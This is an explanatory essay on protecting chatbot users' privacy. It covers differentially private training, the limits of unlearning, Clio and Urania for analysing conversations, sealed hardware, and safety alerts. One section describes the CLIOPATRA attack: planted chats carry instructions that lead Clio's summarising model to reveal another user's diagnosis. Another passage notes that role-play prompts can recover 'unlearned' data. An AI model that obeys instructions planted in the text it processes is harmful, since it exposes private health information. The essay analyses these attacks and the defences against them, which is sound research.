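Suppose C is 1. An ordinary question might have a gradient of length 0.8, which stays as it is. Joanne's unusual message might have one of length 20, which the second step shrinks to 1. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether her message was in the batch. The running total of privacy loss depends on the chance of picking a record, the amount of noise relative to C, and the number of rounds. The developer has to stop training before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

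The developer adds noise once per batch, so the noise affects the average less as the batch grows. Private training therefore uses very large batches. It also takes more computation, because the developer needs a gradient for every record instead of one for the whole batch.

### Protecting a conversation or a person

Differential privacy protects one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. If a record is one conversation, a person with k conversations gets much weaker protection. Under the rule in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026), the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and the allowance δ also grows quickly.

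With an ε of 1 per conversation, the limit is a factor of 2.7 for somebody with one chat, about 20 for somebody with three, and about 22,000 for somebody with ten. For Joanne's fifty chats about her marriage, it is e⁵⁰, a 22-digit number that is too large to be a useful limit. A more careful calculation can give a tighter limit, but people who confide more still get less protection.

*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) compares two ways of protecting the whole user. A developer can keep the conversation as the record and make ε small enough that the rule above still gives a useful limit for each user. Or it can combine all of a user's gradients and cap the size of the total at C, so Joanne's fifty chats together can move the model no further than one chat could. Either way, the model learns less from its heaviest users.

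The combined method also requires the company to know which chats belong to the same person, and companies remove that link when they de-identify chats. A random code for each user would restore the link, but then anyone with the data could group Joanne's fifty chats together. Protecting each user also doesn't fully protect Darren, since his sister and his colleagues may write about him too.

### What it costs in quality

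The largest public demonstration of differentially private training is Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way from the start on 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Training ran for 100,000 rounds, each using about 518,000 records.

Google's privacy guarantee applied to each 1,024-token sequence rather than to each person. A long document could fill several sequences, and Google counted repeated copies separately. The simple rule for groups of sequences gives no guarantee for someone whose writing fills 13 or more, because the allowance δ then exceeds 1.

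Google found no memorisation in VaultGemma when it ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million passages, while its non-private Gemma models showed some. But VaultGemma performs roughly like a non-private model from five years earlier. On the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, it scored 11%, against 40% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 and 6% for OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

Lower quality can mean false statements as well as clumsy writing. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific subjects, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, although its training data was too old to include the articles.

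In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and repeated some of them 900 times. With an ε of 13 or below, the model learned none of them. The experiment was small, and a company with millions of chats could do better, but the result points to a difficulty for health questions. The noise that keeps a model from learning about Darren can also keep it from learning a rare side effect that a few dozen patients describe.

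Companies do not have to train the whole model privately to protect chats. If they use chats only for fine-tuning, they can protect them by fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model privately, which may reduce performance less. Zhao and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with an ε of 8 for each prompt. They kept 85% to 90% of the usual improvement on two sets of mathematics problems, but only 45% on a test of common sense. A program could check those answers automatically, but it could not check a reply to Joanne the same way, so it is uncertain how well the result would carry over.

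Methods described as "private" also differ in what they protect. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a way of training on people's choices between two answers that hides which answer a person preferred, but not the message they wrote. A company that advertises differential privacy should therefore state both its ε (the limit on privacy loss) and what it counts as a record.

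Some researchers think DP-SGD guards against the wrong threat. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that it protects against someone who holds the model's parameters, whereas users of a hosted chatbot see only its answers. That objection is reasonable if the concern is strangers prying through the chatbot. But employees can access the parameters, thieves might steal them, and a company might later publish them, after which users can't withdraw their messages.

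### Why deleting a chat leaves the model unchanged

If Joanne deletes her chat after the company has trained a model on it, the stored text disappears but the model doesn't change. Training on her message slightly changed a very large number of parameters rather than storing the message in one place, and other texts changed the same parameters. The company can't simply subtract her message's effect, because later adjustments started from parameters it had already changed and would have been different without it.

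Approximate unlearning alters a finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on certain text. A common method reverses the usual training step on that text, adjusting the model's parameters to make the text less probable, with further training on other text to preserve the rest of the model's abilities. The company needs a copy of the message to do this, so it can't use the method if it has already erased the chat from storage, as Joanne asked.

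After unlearning, a model often retains more than it appears to. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, concludes that they tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it. It cites a test in which specially written prompts recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten material without access to the model's parameters. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) notes that a model may pass the standard tests and still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. *BLUR* (2025) reports that a little further training, even on text only loosely related to the information, can bring it back.

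Such tests can also be too harsh. According to *SoK*, the technique behind some of the constructed prompts can make a model produce things it never learned. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests add so much new information to the model that they reteach it the answer. They conclude that current tests can both overstate and understate success. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that unlearning can also remove knowledge closely related to the deleted material while the model's general test scores stay high. For example, a model made to forget Joanne's chat might get worse at answering questions about sertraline.

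Most unlearning research concerns facts that appear many times in the training data. A single chat should be easier to remove because there is less of it to find, but its removal is harder to verify. If the model never repeated Joanne's message before unlearning, its not repeating the message afterwards doesn't show that unlearning worked. A fair test would compare it with a model trained on the same data without her chat, but a company that had such a model could use it instead of unlearning.

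If a company has to guarantee that none of a chat's influence remains, for instance because a regulator has ordered it, the only sure remedy is to retrain without the chat. A single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* notes, so no company will do that for each request. But if the chat entered only during fine-tuning, the company can go back to the pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning without it. If the chat went into a small adapter, the company can discard the adapter. Retraining is most expensive when chats have gone into pretraining, which is a good reason to keep them out of it. The company would also have to check whether it had used the old model's answers to train a newer one.

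Differential privacy would remove much of the need for unlearning. If a company trained with an ε of 1 for each user, its model would already be close to one trained without any one user's data, so deleting that data would change little.

### What companies use on consumer chats

Redaction is the method in everyday use. OpenAI redacts personal details before human review and says it uses a fine-tuned version of Privacy Filter in its privacy work. De Bourcy and colleagues list preparing training text among the filter's intended uses, but that doesn't establish that every ChatGPT conversation passes through it before training. Anthropic says it de-identifies the chats it keeps for training, and Google separates the chats it sends for review from the user's account.

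Differential privacy has been used to train published models such as VaultGemma, but VaultGemma was not trained on private chats, and it is no evidence that Google trains Gemini this way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's consumer information about training mainly covers settings, storage periods and de-identification. A company that had applied differential privacy to users' chats would have a good reason to publish its ε.

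Unlearning is still mostly a research subject, so in practice a deleted chat stops affecting users only when the company replaces the model. Even then, some effect may remain if the company trained the new model on the old one's answers.

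## Detecting danger without exposing the conversation

Redaction doesn't help much with safety monitoring, because the details that identify Joanne also show how much danger she is in. Other techniques keep her words intact but restrict who can read them, or what information leaves the system after software has processed them.

### Studying groups of chats

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

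1. A language model summarises each chat, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups the summaries that are closest.
3. Clio drops any group with too few chats or too few accounts.
4. A stronger model writes a title and short description for each group from a sample of its summaries.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

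The system might summarize Joanne's message as "asks whether an antidepressant can make anxiety worse at first" and group it with others about the side effects of psychiatric drugs. Analysts would learn the size of the group but nothing about her school or Darren.

To test how well Clio sorts conversations, the researchers had a model write 19,476 chats on known subjects. Clio put 94% of them in the correct one of 20 broad categories. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects, perhaps partly because Claude was reluctant to write realistic examples. Analysing 100,000 chats cost about $49, so a company could afford to do it often.

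They also looked for leaks in 5,000 real chats. A model judged that private information appeared in about 10% of the chats, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the group descriptions. If groups averaged 100 chats, as in the researchers' cost estimate, there were only about 50 descriptions, and finding no leaks in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

Clio is good at finding dangers that many chats share. It helped Anthropic discover a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also showed that the company's safety classifiers wrongly flagged harmless combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, but flagged only 31% of the chats in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. A company could also use Clio to look for distress that its classifiers missed. If hundreds of people wrote "SH" for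 self-harm, as one user of the Ash chatbot did, Clio might group their chats together. It would never surface another Ash user's private code of shapes and colours, because it drops groups that small.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't pick out a single case of extreme misuse. It can lead to a particular person only when Anthropic removes some of the protections that keep people anonymous. To find people who break its rules, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can then link the results to accounts and read flagged chats.

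Anthropic (2026) found that mistakes are hard to catch with its tool, now called Anthropic Insights, because nobody can read the chats behind a group. In its guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns that a model asked to name a problem in every chat will find one. If researchers asked "What sign of distress does this user show?", the model would probably find distress in requests for recipes.

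### How an attacker could get a diagnosis out of Clio

Clio's protections depend heavily on instructions to language models, which an attacker can try to override with other instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted chats that made a copy of Clio reveal what somebody else had written.

Suppose Darren knows that Joanne has panic attacks and wants to find out which drug she takes. He opens a few accounts and submits 49 chats about a woman of her age with panic attacks. Each contains instructions for the summarising model to name any drug mentioned in the group. If the minimum group size is 50, Clio keeps the group only if her chat joins his, so any description it publishes will be about her.

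The researchers tested this with 100 invented medical chats, hiding each one among 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the best attack identified the disease for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the same facts. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description matched the patient, named a disease for 17% of patients and was right every time. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, the cautious attacker still identified the disease for 2% of patients.

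Clio's final privacy check caught none of the 163 leaking descriptions in a test across four families of models, and it gave more than half of them the best possible rating. The checking model's reasoning was that age, sex and a common illness don't identify anyone, but these details can identify a person the reader already has in mind.

Anthropic considers planted chats impractical because it publishes the sampling period only after a study, random sampling would have to select the planted chats, and staff check every description before release. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of the 2026 studies and failed. But they worked from finished results, so they couldn't test planted chats.

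Random sampling seems the strongest of these defences. If Anthropic analysed one chat in 100, Darren would have to submit about 4,900 chats to get 49 into the sample, and Joanne's chat would have only a 1% chance of being included. Human checking is weaker because the attack can look harmless. In a stealthier version, Clio described the group as asking for a paper on the link between covid-19 and the patient's disease. A company that ran such a tool on every chat to look for danger would lose the protection of sampling.

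### Adding a mathematical guarantee

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) relies on differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the output, rather than on a model following privacy instructions. The system adds random noise when it chooses groups of chats and measures their sizes. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a prepared list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes each group's description from the most common keywords. That model never receives the chats, so an instruction planted in a chat can't make it repeat Joanne's words.

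In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) tested whether an attacker could tell that a particular sensitive chat was in the data. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. The small difference suggests that the attack was weak, not that Clio was nearly as safe as Urania. Annamalai and colleagues' attack shows the difference better. Even with ε, the limit on privacy loss, set at a very loose 25, only 15% to 51% of the diseases the attacker named from Urania's output were right, depending on the model. With ε at 50, the attacker was right every time against one version of Urania.

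The noise that hides individuals also hides rare subjects. At the weakest privacy setting that Liu and colleagues tried, Urania captured 72% of the topics in the simplified Clio's output. At the strongest, it captured 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting had a total ε of about 5, so the output could in theory change someone's estimate of the odds that a chat was in the data by as much as a factor of about 150.

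Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, describe a newer method in which a category discovered in the chats appears in the results only if its noisy count exceeds

1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

where σ is the amount of noise, δ is the small allowance for failure, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 10 and δ is one in a million, the threshold is about 49. Suppose ten people in the sample mentioned the same dangerous online challenge. The noise would have to add 39 to their count, which would happen about once in 17,000 runs. SHIP partly makes up for this by asking a model which categories are probably missing. That helps with dangers people already know about, but much less with new ones.

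More data also helps, because the noise stays the same size while the counts grow. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images and found roughly 800 groups without anyone reading a prompt. The total ε was at most 0.04, which limits the shift in the odds to about 4%. A similar study could show that more people were writing about suicide in January than in June, but it couldn't lead anyone to Joanne. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it would protect her less if she had fifty conversations.

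### Processing chats in sealed hardware

Urania limits what a study reveals, but the company still holds the chats. Confidential computing is meant to stop the company from reading them by processing them in isolated hardware, where the server's operator cannot read the data. The processor encrypts the memory it uses, so an administrator who copied that memory would get scrambled data.

Before sending anything, Joanne's phone would check what software the server was running, a step called attestation. The server's processor would sign a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The phone would compare the fingerprint with a public list, then encrypt her message so that only that program could open it. The model would compute its reply inside the sealed hardware and send it back encrypted.

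Apple has used this approach since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to Christakis, it is designed so that Apple can't store or access the data. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp runs on sealed hardware from AMD and Nvidia. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025, first for suggestions on Pixel phones and for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech. According to InfoQ (2025), outside companies run relays that hide the user's internet address from Google. Confer, an independent chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging app Signal, also runs models in sealed hardware and encrypts stored conversations with a key that stays with the user.

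If the company publishes its code, outsiders can read it to see whether the program saves messages, and check that its fingerprint matches the one the servers report. They can't rule out undiscovered bugs or confirm remotely that nobody has tampered with the machine. TechInformed reports that an external auditor validated the initial design of Private AI Compute, but that doesn't guarantee that every server follows the design.

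Researchers have also attacked the hardware directly. In an attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, a university team used parts that cost less than $1,000 to build a device that connects between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, and used the Intel keys to make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one. The attack requires physical access, which chip makers generally don't promise to protect against. But the company Joanne wants to keep out runs the data centre, so it has that access.

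Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, concede that Google's guarantees are subject to "known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs" (trusted execution environments, or sealed hardware). The protection is still worth having, because the company's staff would have to attack their own servers to read a sealed chat, whereas a contractor in Project Lily can read a user's chat through a dashboard.

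### Detection that reports to nobody

A classifier can run on Joanne's phone, or next to the chatbot inside the sealed hardware, and pass its score only to the software that writes the reply, so the company doesn't receive it. If the score is high, the chatbot asks her directly about suicide, shows a helpline number and offers to help her write to her sister. Then it discards the score. This can help people who are willing to accept help, but it does nothing for someone who closes the app, or for the intended victim of a user who is planning violence.

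The company could still measure how well this worked. Lagzdin and Ramage describe how Google studies its Recorder app. If a user has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, the phone may encrypt a transcript and attach a list of the processing steps it permits. A sealed key service releases the key only to those steps. A language model running in a sealed environment assigns the transcript to a topic, and Google receives only noisy totals, with a differential privacy ε of 1 per user.

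If a chatbot company used the same method to count distressed users, counting each user once, the noise would typically change a total by about one. The company would know almost exactly how many of a million users had written about suicide. A second model inside the sealed system could grade the chatbot's replies, as Google suggests doing for Recorder's summaries. Staff might learn that 9% of replies to suicidal users were bad, but they couldn't read one to find out why. They would have to test possible explanations on conversations from volunteers.

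Scanning on people's own devices has a bad reputation because of a plan Apple announced in August 2021. iPhones would compare photos with known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, and Apple would report accounts with enough matches. Security researchers objected, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by computer scientists Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and colleagues, argues that scanning a file before encryption defeats the purpose of encrypting it. A government could also make the company search for something else, such as political material, by changing a list that users can't inspect.

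A detector that only changes the chatbot's reply sends nothing out of the system, and the chatbot has to process Joanne's message anyway. But a single software update could add a reporting step. Sealed servers offer some protection, because altering the program would change its fingerprint and phones could refuse to connect to it. If the detector runs in an app on Joanne's phone, the app may update itself overnight without a comparable warning. The detector also shouldn't keep a log on the phone, where Darren might find it.

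### Sealed Mode and separate health spaces

Christakis combines several of these protections in a proposal called Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled part of a chatbot for conversations about health and wellbeing. The company wouldn't train on the conversations or use them for advertising, and would delete them quickly by default. Memories from these chats would stay separate from the rest of the chatbot, and Joanne could view and delete them. Staff could read a chat only in exceptional cases, under set criteria and with a record of each access. Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode would let Joanne return to the same subject two weeks later. Christakis leaves open whether regulators, certification bodies or the companies should oversee it, but insists that someone independent be able to check it.

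ChatGPT Health already works partly like this. When OpenAI launched it in January 2026, the company said it would not train its foundation models on Health conversations and would keep their memories separate from ordinary chats. But the conversations aren't end-to-end encrypted, so OpenAI can still open them. The separation also depends on where people write. Joanne might start by complaining about Darren in an ordinary chat and mention the sertraline there ten messages later.

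Christakis's proposal for a Sealed Mode does not settle whether staff would be unable to read a sealed chat or only forbidden to. He wants encryption that limits what staff can do, but he also allows human access in exceptional cases and narrow safety exceptions to the ban on training. If staff can open a chat in an emergency, the company must be able to open it, and a court could order the company to do so. Christakis leaves the balance between encryption and safety overrides to the companies. That is reasonable for an early proposal, but users would need to know which kind of protection they were getting.

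### Joanne's message with a plan added

Suppose Joanne's message now ends by saying that she has decided how she would kill herself and that she will do it on Friday. The table compares an ordinary ChatGPT account that has no trusted contact with two possible chats that the company can't open. It assumes that the software recognises the danger in all three.

| | Ordinary chat, no contact | Sealed chat, help in the chat only | Sealed chat, contact chosen beforehand |
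|---|---|---|---|
| What Joanne gets | Direct questions, a helpline number | The same | The same, and a warning that the software will alert her sister |
| Who else can learn of the plan | OpenAI's staff, and the police if they request the chat | Nobody, unless she tells them | Her sister learns that there is a serious concern, but not the details |
| What the company holds | The readable chat and any safety scores | Encrypted text | Encrypted text, and possibly a record that it sent an alert |
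| What it misses | Nobody close to her hears of it | The same, and the police can't get the chat if she disappears | Anything the software underestimates; nobody checks for false alarms |

If Joanne's chat were sealed without a contact, she would probably lose little help, because OpenAI appears to offer her nothing beyond ChatGPT's reply, which a sealed chatbot could also give. She would lose the chance that the police could trace her through her messages if somebody reported her missing. In return, she might be more willing to mention Friday.

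Naming her sister as a contact adds the only person who could come to her house. But software would have to decide when to alert her sister, without the human reviewers that OpenAI uses for Trusted Contact. At the invented rates used earlier, and if everyone had a contact, replacing the reviewers with a strict classifier would have three effects per million users: there would be 180 fewer correct alerts, the number of false alerts would stay the same, and strangers would read the chats of 11,335 fewer people.

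The software could ask Joanne to do the reviewers' job by telling her that it will write to her sister in ten minutes unless she cancels. This would prevent many false alarms, since a novelist would cancel, but some people who were determined to die would cancel too. Her phone should send the alert, because otherwise the company would learn whose account had triggered it.

### When somebody else is in danger

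If nobody can read a chatbot's conversations, people can't judge whether to refer a user to the police. Suppose a user tells a sealed chatbot that he is going to attack a school. The software could refuse to help and end the conversation, but nobody could review what he wrote. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the employees who wanted to contact the Canadian police would have had nothing to read. The conditions that Cheon and colleagues propose for police referrals would also be impossible to meet, because they require a person to judge the danger.

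A company could program the sealed software to release a chat to reviewers when its score for violence passed a threshold. If the code were public, outsiders could confirm that nothing else triggered a release. But every false alarm would expose a private conversation, and false alarms would probably outnumber real plans. Publishing the rule would also help people evade it, though outsiders couldn't check it if it were secret.

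Users could be allowed to unseal their own chats, for example to show a counsellor what they had written. Joanne might find that easier than explaining everything again, but somebody planning an attack wouldn't unseal theirs. Restricting sealed chats to health wouldn't solve the problem either, because that person could start a sealed chat by asking about insomnia.

Sealed chats are therefore easiest to defend for suicidal adults, who may talk more if nobody can report them and who can choose a contact in advance. For threats against other people, a company has to either accept that it will miss some or keep the ability to read the chats.
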